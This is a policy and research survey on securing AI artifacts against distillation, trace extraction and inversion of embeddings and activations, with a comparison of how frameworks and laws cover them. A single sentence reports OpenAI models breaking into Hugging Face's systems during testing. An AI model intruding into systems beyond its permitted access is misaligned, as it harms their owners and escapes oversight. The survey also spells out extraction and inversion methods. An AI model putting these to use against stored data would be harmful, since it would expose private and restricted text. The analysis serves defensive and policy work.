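In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argued that protecting exact traces matters for cyber safety. O'Shei (2026) summarizes the supporting experiment in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work, then applied light reinforcement learning. Students given exact traces outperformed those given summaries. This is consistent with Javaheri and colleagues' finding that summaries were nearly useless until a helper expanded them. O'Shei doesn't mention a test of reconstructed traces, which would show how much protection hiding the originals gives.

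OpenAI has made extraction much harder. In its own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to supervise agents, because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. With only a summary, a customer may notice a mistake too late to stop it.

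### Do the results carry over to dangerous skills?

Mathematical ability is easier to copy than most abilities. A program can check the answers, so reinforcement learning takes few resources. The missing steps also usually follow from the visible ones, so even a weak helper can fill them in.

Hacking has the first of these advantages, because a program can often test whether an attack on a practice system worked. Defenses that fail after reinforcement learning in mathematics may well fail in hacking too, though the poor results on LiveCodeBench make this less certain. Long attacks also depend on how real systems respond, which a helper can't work out from a summary.

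In biology and chemistry, checking an answer may take a laboratory experiment. A copier could use another model to grade answers, but the grader in the hazardous-chemistry experiments missed many mistakes, so training on its grades would reward wrong answers. A helper that lacks a crucial fact also can't reconstruct it unless the fact appears in the answer or summary. Defenses might therefore work better in these fields than in mathematics.

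But hiding the reasoning protects little if the answers contain the dangerous knowledge. The gains in those chemistry experiments came from ordinary answers, without any hidden traces. Blocking answers in a dangerous field limits copying more directly. Javaheri and colleagues cite a reported case in which Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions foiled a rival developer's attempt to improve its own model's hacking ability. The same refusals deny help to people who defend computer systems.

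## What do leaked embeddings and activations reveal?

Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, its activations and stored text embeddings often contain enough information to rebuild the text they came from, but very little of the ability of the model that produced them. Because nobody can read them directly, people may guard them less carefully than the original documents.

### Three things called embeddings

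Researchers use the word "embedding" for three different things, and a thief would learn something different from each.

| | What it contains | Example of its size | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token table | One row of weights for each token the model knows | 128,256 rows of 8,192 numbers in Llama 3 70B | A small part of the model |
| Text embedding | One vector for a whole passage | 1,536 numbers for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Much of the passage |
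| Activations | One vector for each token at each layer | 4,096 numbers per token and layer in Llama 3.1 8B | Often the whole prompt |

The token table, the model's first step, turns each token into a list of numbers. It contains nothing that users wrote. Like the output matrix that researchers extracted through an API, it can't produce text without the rest of the model, so the gap recovered is zero.

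A model called an encoder turns a passage into a vector called an embedding, often by averaging the activations of all the passage's tokens. A search program embeds the user's question and looks for the stored vectors closest to it. At 32 bits per number, a vector from OpenAI's encoder takes up about 6 KB, while a 70-character sentence takes up 70 bytes, so the vector has ample room for the whole sentence. But an encoder only has to place similar texts close together, so experiments are needed to show how much of the wording can be recovered from the vector.

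### Guess, embed, compare, correct

In 2023, John X. Morris and others introduced vec2text, a method for turning an embedding back into text. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model, the inverter, writes a first guess from the stolen embedding.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the encoder that produced the stolen embedding.
3. The attacker subtracts the guess's embedding from the stolen one.
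4. A second model, the corrector, reads the guess, both embeddings and the difference, and writes a better guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the guesses stop getting closer.

Here is an invented example with embeddings of only two numbers. The stolen embedding is (0.80, 0.60).

| Guess | Its embedding | Difference from the stolen one |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting is on Monday | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.20, −0.20) |
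| The meeting has moved to Monday | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.09, −0.11) |
| The meeting has moved to Tuesday | (0.80, 0.60) | (0, 0) |

The original experiment recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Seputis, Langerak and colleagues (2025) repeated it in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, using the trained models that Morris's team published.

| Method | Exact matches in 2023 | Exact matches in the reproduction |
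|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 0% | 0% |
| 50 corrections | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| 50 corrections, keeping several candidate texts at each step | 92.0% | 94.0% |

These texts were only about 25 words long and came from the collection the inverter was trained on. With a different encoder and texts of 81 tokens, both teams recovered only 8% of the texts exactly. They still recovered most of the words, with a token overlap score of 84 out of 100. For biomedical texts of about 127 tokens, which are closer to what a dangerous document might contain, the score was 60 in the original study and 43 in the reproduction.

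Meaningless text is harder to recover from embeddings, but some of it can still be recovered. Seputis and colleagues tested vec2text on leaked passwords, which it had not been trained to recover. It recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones.

### Commercial encoders

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for two commercial encoders and one older open encoder, GTR-base. They tested it on 800 texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of reconstructions that matched the original exactly, ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces.

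| Text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The attack made at most five corrections and kept only one candidate at a time, so an attacker who made more corrections or kept more candidates might recover more. But the health questions often began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", and Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how many questions a language model could guess without the embedding. The questions also weren't medical records, so the 47.4% figure is weak evidence about hospital data.

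Training the two models for OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which costs roughly $600 at $2 per processor-hour, plus the API fees for embedding millions of training passages. The attacker also needs access to the encoder, which anyone can get if it is a commercial service but not if a company keeps it private.

### Inversion without a new inverter

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require training an inverter for each encoder. A general language model proposes ways to continue a text, and the method keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. A correction model then revises the results. Training the correction model took ten minutes with embeddings from one encoder, and it also improved results for three others.

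This method is less exact than vec2text. On 32-token passages, it reached token overlap scores of 50 to 60, taking 90 seconds per passage on one graphics processor. A test on real emails from the energy company Enron, using GPT-4 as the grader, found that over 80% of the reconstructions leaked some information about the original, however little. Even a garbled reconstruction could give a spy enough information. One still showed that the writer was congratulating someone on a promotion.

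The new zero-shot method also weakens one defense. Seputis and colleagues confirmed that adding a little random noise to stored embeddings blocks vec2text without much harm to search, but the zero-shot method still works at the noise level they found best. Rounding the embeddings to 8 bits may be more practical, since there is no noise level to tune. On five collections of text, rounding barely changed search quality and lowered a score for how well the recovered text matched the original's word sequences from 36–63 to 16–27. However, the inverter was trained on unrounded embeddings, and one trained on rounded embeddings might do better.

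### Recovering prompts from activations

Activations usually reveal more than a text embedding because they include a separate vector for every token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different texts produce different activations. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same activations.

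*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that this means there is only one correct answer, and the difficulty is finding it efficiently. The activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point, so someone who has the model can recover the text one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, trying every token at each position of a 100-token prompt takes at most 12.8 million attempts, compared with 128,256^100 for trying every possible prompt of that length. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers the exact text in time proportional to its length.

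Attackers can also train a classifier to recognize tokens from their activations. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B with prompts for an image generator.

| Layer | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98–99% |
| 5 | 93–94% |
| 10 | 83–84% |

By the proof, the activations of later layers still determine the text, so the decline in scores probably reflects the limits of this classifier and doesn't mean that those layers are safe. The classifier also trained on 80% of the same collection of prompts, an advantage that a real attacker might lack.

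Activations can leak when a company spreads a model's layers over several machines or runs it in someone else's data center. Huang and colleagues propose keeping the user's text in protected hardware and adding random numbers to the activations before sending them to an ordinary processor for multiplication. The protected hardware then removes the effect of the random numbers. In their tests, the method cut the share of prompt tokens recovered from over 97% to about 1.3%, without changing the model's answers.

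### When the documents are dangerous

Someone who inverts an embedding recovers a document rather than a model. They gain nothing if the document is already public. The danger comes from indexes of restricted documents, such as unpublished laboratory protocols or reports of unfixed software flaws.

Such a document could supply the information that an available model lacks. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, models that had never trained on dangerous biology could still answer questions about a paper when its abstract was in the prompt. Someone who has the document would still need a model capable of using it, and open-weight models may already be good enough.

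Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, tested a kind of index that stores about a thousand vectors per page image. They trained an image generator on about 683,000 public pages and used it to redraw other pages from their stored vectors alone. A text-reading program found 47% of the original words in the redrawn pages, and 45% of the numbers, capitalized words and acronyms. When the researchers searched 19,252 pages with a redrawn page as the query, the original came first 98.4% of the time.

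Shuffling or merging each page's vectors cut the share of recovered words to about 8%. But a model trained to reorder shuffled vectors raised the share of original pages ranked first from 3.8% to 93.5%. Liu and colleagues didn't find a way to undo merging. The attack was weaker on a second encoder, where the original page ranked first 70.2% of the time. On that encoder, the attack recovered fewer words than returning the most similar training page did.

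A procedure that is missing half its quantities might be useless to a novice, but an expert or a capable model could perhaps fill in the gaps. No experiment described here tested this with dangerous documents. A thief may not need to invert the embeddings at all, because a system that shows documents to a language model has to store their text. If the text is in the same database as the embeddings, the thief can read it directly.

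### DNA and protein sequences

Biologists also use embeddings to share and compare genetic sequences. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) tried to recover short stretches of human DNA from three models' embeddings. They scored each result from 0 to 1, with higher scores for sequences that needed fewer letters changed, inserted or deleted to match the original. Random sequences scored 0.34 to 0.44.

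For Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from all domains of life, recovery was almost perfect at 15 to 20 letters but fell to 0.67 at 100. For the Nucleotide Transformer, it fell from 0.98 at 10 letters to 0.68 at 100. Recovery was lowest for DNABERT-2, with scores of 0.51 to 0.56. Even partial recovery can expose a person's identity. Using DNA from 32 known sites where people often differ, the attack on Evo 2 identified the right person among 1,000 at least 99% of the time.

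Al-Saidi, Ayday and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Win–Win possible?*, had less success with 20-letter sequences. Their attack recovered 25% to 47% of the letters across 13 models, where random guessing would recover 25%. It predicted each letter separately and trained on about 32,000 sequences, while Kreuer and colleagues used a million or more for each sequence length, so the poorer results may be due more to a weaker attack than to safer embeddings. DNABERT-2 was hard to invert in both studies.

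These results suggest that a single vector for a whole gene, which usually has hundreds or thousands of letters, would reveal little of its exact sequence. A database with a separate vector for each short stretch could reveal much more, and vectors for individual positions could reveal nearly everything. *Learning Latent Protein Languages for Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which isn't a study of attacks, compressed a protein model's activations into one code per amino acid, and a decoder identified 99.81% of the amino acids from these codes. Recovering a sequence matters for misuse only if the sequence is secret, as with an unpublished design. Nobody in these studies tested dangerous sequences, and the DNA experiments used only human DNA.

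### Copying the model from its activations

Activations can reveal a linear layer's weights if an attacker records enough of the layer's inputs and outputs to solve for them, as with the simple models that researchers copied through APIs. Huang and colleagues warn about this and rely on protected hardware to hide both the inputs and the outputs. If the weight matrix has 4,096 rows, the attacker needs at least 4,096 independent inputs. The recorded outputs alone then contain at least as many numbers as the matrix, so the attacker wouldn't save any data by stealing these records instead of the weights. The records are a risk mainly if the developer protects them less carefully than the weights.

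A copier could also use activations for distillation, training a student to match the teacher's internal numbers as well as its outputs. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026) tested whether this helps. The teacher had 3.4 billion weights, and students of the same size had the same computing budget. The table averages each method's best scores on five tests of language understanding and everyday knowledge.

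| What the student learned from | 123 million weights | 735 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 50.4 | 60.3 |
| Text and the teacher's logits | 52.1 | 61.7 |
| Text, logits and activations together | 52.3 | 61.5 |
| Activations first, then text and logits | 51.8 | 61.4 |
| Teacher's own score | 67.5 | 67.5 |

Adding activations brought no consistent gain over using logits alone. Students that learned from activations first predicted web text slightly better, but the larger student's typical probability for the correct next token rose by only about 0.2%. Earlier studies had reported clearer benefits, but Guigon and colleagues suggest that many of them gave the activation method more computing power or tuned the ordinary method less carefully. Most of the earlier studies also used other kinds of language model.

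Activations might still help in other circumstances. The students had activations from only one of the teacher's 34 layers, and they always had its logits too. A copier with activations but no logits might gain more. Nobody tested a narrow or dangerous skill.

Even so, activations are an impractical way to copy a model. One layer of this teacher produces 2,560 numbers per token, or 5 KB at 16 bits each. Storing that layer's output for 150 billion tokens, about the size of the study's text collection, would take around 770 TB, compared with 6.8 GB for the teacher's weights.

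## Which artifacts do security frameworks and laws cover?

Most security rules for AI protect a model's weights. They were written mainly with the theft of a whole model in mind, so they clearly cover a copy of the full weights, but it is often unclear whether they cover an adapter or a steering vector. A separate group of measures, nearly all from 2026, deals with the answers that foreign companies collect for distillation.

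### What RAND protects, and why

Several later rules and company policies build on a framework from the US research organization RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts to develop it. The framework covers "the learnable parameters of AI models", meaning the weights and the biases (constants that a layer adds). It doesn't cover the training data, the source code, or the architecture (the plan of the layers).

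RAND gives two reasons for this choice. The first is that the weights contain the results of all the expensive work of making a model. A thief with the data and code would still have to pay for training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. If the thief had the weights, they would need only the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

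The second reason is that weights are easier to guard. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many employees need to know it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer doesn't control it. But few employees need to read the weights, so a company can put them behind an interface that lets programs use them without copying them.

This reasoning fits small artifacts badly because RAND assumes that a frontier model takes up terabytes, which makes copying it easier to notice. An adapter may take up only 80 MB, and a steering vector 8 KB. An adapter still fits the definition, since it consists of learnable parameters. A trained steering vector arguably fits too, but one computed by subtracting one average activation from another doesn't, even though both serve the same purpose.

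RAND's framework more clearly covers compressed copies, since its evidence that leading models have already leaked includes the Mistral leak, which was of a quantized copy. Its coverage of distillation is less clear. RAND includes "mimicry" of the weights but excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs, which is how most copiers collect answers. It also excludes models that anyone can download, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. If a company trains a private adapter for a public model, the framework therefore excludes the base model and doesn't address the adapter.

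### Levels of protection for weights and methods

RAND defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the levels to the methods behind a model.

| Level | Attacker | What protecting methods requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt | Good industry practice |
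| 3 | Organized criminals and insiders | Data classification, insider-threat programs, divided networks, supplier checks |
| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | Isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Stricter versions of the level 4 measures |

The newer framework covers "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that improve AI systems. It includes methods for quantization, distillation and efficient fine-tuning, but excludes weights and raw datasets. It would therefore cover a new way to train adapters but not the finished adapter.

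Methods matter here because they are often part of the complement, for example when someone has to finish training a stolen checkpoint. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights work immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains later, if the thief has the data, computing power and engineers to use it. They suggest that methods applied after pretraining may deserve particular attention, because a small team could use them to strengthen a freely available model.

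The researchers identified 44 ways to obtain such methods. The 20 experts they consulted thought non-technical routes, such as spying and exploiting weaknesses in staff procedures, were highly feasible for attackers at every level. Employees may also give away a simple idea in conversation. Protecting methods at levels 4 and 5 would therefore restrict daily work more than protecting weights would, so a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

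In both frameworks, the levels describe attackers rather than artifacts. So a company could protect its main model at level 3 and still keep adapters trained on sensitive data in ordinary storage, unless it decides the adapters need the same protection.

### What the companies committed to

The leading developers' published commitments also focus on whole models and their weights. In May 2025, Anthropic applied a stricter standard, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4, with measures to make its weights harder to steal, including limits on outgoing data. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires stronger security once a model reaches a capability level it calls "High". Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may no longer describe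 what they do.

Basing security on tested capability rather than size has the advantage that a small model can qualify for protection if it is dangerous. But for this to work, the developer has to test an adapter with a suitable base model, and a checkpoint after some further training.

### State and European law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers. The law defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training".

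That definition describes a single number, so a checkpoint or a fragment of a model probably counts. A quantized copy probably counts too, since its numbers still come from training. An adapter is harder to classify because its numbers come from training but sit in a separate file, so a court would have to decide whether they are "in" the frontier model. Text embeddings and answers aren't parameters.

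The law leaves much of the content of safety and security plans to developers. When SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described publishing these plans as one of their main shared requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among governments on this approach. A developer that doesn't mention adapters or checkpoints in its plan may therefore have promised little about them.

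Both state laws also generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, for an event to count as a critical safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would drop that requirement. Under SB 53, theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a stolen checkpoint that the thief is still training.

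The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model if the computing power for the copy cost more than $5 million. This applied even if the copy itself had not reached the law's threshold for training compute.

Much dangerous copying could cost less than that. All of DeepSeek-R1's training after pretraining cost about $295,000, and training an open-weight model on 5,000 chemistry answers would cost a tiny fraction of that amount. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, so the June text can't be relied on to match the law now in force.

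The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security measures protect "unreleased model parameters" throughout a model's life, which should include checkpoints. An explanatory passage in the AI Act is broader, suggesting that developers secure "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets".

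The code exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This exemption resembles the baseline in the gap-recovered formula, because stealing such a model would add little to what is already available. The exemption is hard to apply to a model that is weaker than downloadable models overall but stronger in one dangerous field.

### The abandoned export rule

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a license to export some model weights to many countries. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department said it would rescind it and would not enforce it in the meantime.

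The rule treated model weights as something that could be exported, like a weapon design. That approach would have suited a weights file copied to a foreign data center, but not the model's answers sent to a foreign customer, which can carry some of the same capability.

### Measures against distillation

On April 23, 2026, the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, on copying AI models through their answers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it went to the heads of federal departments and agencies and described industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China. The announced measures, according to the trade magazine Security Management, are sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, and developing best practices with them.

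Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, argued that copied abilities might not last, because companies that depend on distillation will be in a weak position as detection improves (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). This may be true of companies that need new answers for every model, but it is less true of someone who wants one dangerous capability, because they can keep using the answers they have already saved.

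Critics doubted that the memorandum would achieve much. Lawfare didn't expect it to frighten Chinese developers. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), called for specific ways to hold copiers accountable and for a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from June 2026, directs senior defense and intelligence officials to work with companies to keep advanced models from being stolen, copied or compromised (GovExec, 2026). The companies' participation is voluntary. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* quotes the memorandum's phrase "willing private-sector companies" and reports that a classified annex was due within 90 days.

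In a joint advisory in September, NSA, CISA and the FBI made more specific recommendations. They advised companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that the answers make worse training data. Altering only those responses would spare other customers the loss of accuracy that comes with altering every response, but detectors make mistakes. In the earlier example of a very large service where copying is rare, three out of four alarms were false, so most of the altered answers would have gone to honest customers. A deliberately worsened answer could harm a customer who relies on the model for medicine or engineering.

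Two bills in Congress address distillation directly. The Next Web reports that one of them, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, was introduced on April 15, 2026, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a House committee advanced it a week later. The bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

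The other bill, the bipartisan AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. A definition based on the copier's country would leave out a domestic group that collected a few thousand dangerous answers.

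Three broader bills would regulate frontier AI through a new office in the Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | How it would control models |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluations, and government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions |

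All three would let the government block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would also be tested before a company uses them internally, when the most valuable checkpoints and adapters already exist. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Controls on release don't prevent theft. Congress would also need to decide whether a compressed or fine-tuned version requires a new evaluation.

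### How the definitions compare

The entries below are interpretations of how each law or framework defines what it protects, not decisions by a court or regulator. "Not addressed" means that the definition doesn't settle whether the artifact is covered. The row for companies summarizes the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Rule | Protected object | Compressed copies, partial weights | Checkpoints | Adapters | Steering vectors | Stored embeddings | Answers, reasoning traces |
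|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security levels (2024) | "learnable parameters" | Probably | Probably | Probably | Only if trained, if at all | No | Not addressed |
| Method security levels (2026) | "techniques, methods, or design know-how" | No | No | Only the training method | Only the method | No | Not addressed |
| Company frameworks (2025) | Models and their weights | Probably | Probably | Not addressed | Not addressed | No | Not addressed |
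| SB 53 | "unreleased model weights" | Probably | Probably | Not addressed | Not addressed | No | No |
| RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | Frontier models and costly distilled copies | Probably | Probably | Not addressed | Not addressed | No | Only a model trained on them |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | "unreleased model parameters" | Probably | Probably | Not addressed | Not addressed | No | No |
| Export rule (abandoned) | Unpublished weights from large training runs | Probably | If past the threshold | Not addressed | Not addressed | No | No |
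| September 2026 advisory | "proprietary functionalities and capabilities" | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the definitions covers stored embeddings. Ordinary rules on trade secrets, personal data or classified information may protect the documents the embeddings were made from, but a company will only apply those rules to the embeddings if it realizes that they can reveal the text.

### Why training compute is a weak test

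Many rules apply only to models whose training took more than a certain number of operations. The threshold is 10^26 in SB 53, as it was in the export rule. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Such a threshold is easy to calculate and spares small developers, but it works only if capability depends closely on training compute.

That link has weakened. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely more on distillation, generated data and reinforcement learning, and rules often don't count the compute these use. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) similarly criticizes lawmakers for assuming that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced models.

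Methods also improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years, far below the original threshold.

A threshold of 10^26 operations already misses capable systems, including some of Anthropic's. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The count includes reinforcement learning, according to a later clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to that post points out that the company's strongest models could have used more, since the claim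 is only about "most" models. Even so, the abandoned export rule would not have covered most of that year's Claude models at its original threshold.

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during testing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had also left this incident outside regulation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

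A threshold ten times lower would still not cover most of what someone does to create or repair an artifact. The estimates below use six operations per weight per token for training and two for running a model. They assume 500 tokens per response in the first row and 1,000 per answer in the second.

| Work done | Operations | Fraction of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a steering vector from 100 responses of an 8-billion-weight model | 8 × 10^14 | 1 in 125 billion |
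| Training a 70-billion-weight model on 5,000 answers | 2.1 × 10^18 | 1 in 48 million |
| Repairing a compressed 1.5-billion-weight model with 1 billion tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 1 in 11 million |
| ZGCM-1's mid-training | 2.7 × 10^22 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Training a model that uses 50 billion weights per token on 400 billion tokens of answers | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1 in 830 |

SB 53 avoids part of this problem by adding the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, so a developer can't take a model below the threshold by modifying it. The law also covers developers who have started a run that they intend to take past the threshold, so a developer can be covered while it has only unfinished checkpoints.

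Adding up training compute doesn't help with distillation, because a student model can gain much of a dangerous capability from the original model's answers without repeating its training, so the student's own total stays low. New York's June 2025 text included a distillation clause meant to fix this, based on where the student's training data came from. Regulators would find that harder to verify than the size of a training run, because the finished student doesn't include a record of which model's answers it was trained on.

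Measuring loss instead of compute has a related weakness. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers use pretraining loss to help set common limits on progress. Kaplan notes that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A base model would therefore have the same pretraining loss whether or not someone also held a reinforcement-learning adapter that made it much more capable.

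### The case against covering everything

A law that protected everything derived from a powerful model would have few gaps, but it would also cover a huge number of harmless files. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models might store 10,000 adapters, for uses such as answering insurance questions or writing in a particular style. If each needed a $1,000 test for dangerous capabilities, testing them all would cost $10 million and might not find any that were dangerous.

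Requiring a license for each checkpoint would also hurt research, because developers would probably stop publishing them. Much of what is known about partial artifacts comes from outsiders who worked with published models, adapters and checkpoints. For example, the researchers who recovered a base model from its fine-tuned versions needed several of those versions. With less of this research, defenders would know less about which artifacts are dangerous.

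Open-weight models raise a different objection. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune, quantize or prune them, or merge them with other models. People can then adapt the model to a neglected language, or run it on a hospital's own computers without sending patients' data elsewhere. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back.

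NTIA recommends judging a restriction by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models, other technologies and published models. By this standard, restricting a steering vector for a public model achieves almost nothing if anyone can compute a similar one. The case against restriction is weaker for an adapter that contains unpublished dangerous facts, because nobody else could recreate it from the public model.

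Enforcement gets harder as files get smaller. A steering vector fits in an email, and the 13-number mathematics adapter would fit on a piece of paper. NTIA notes that people who run large models usually need commercial data centers, whose operators can respond to legal requests, while small models can run almost anywhere. Removing a file from one website also doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

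These difficulties mostly affect rules about who may possess or share an artifact. Requiring a developer to guard its own files is more practical, because the developer knows where they are and can encrypt a small file as easily as a large one. The main burden is restricting which employees can use each file, and it grows with the number of artifacts covered.
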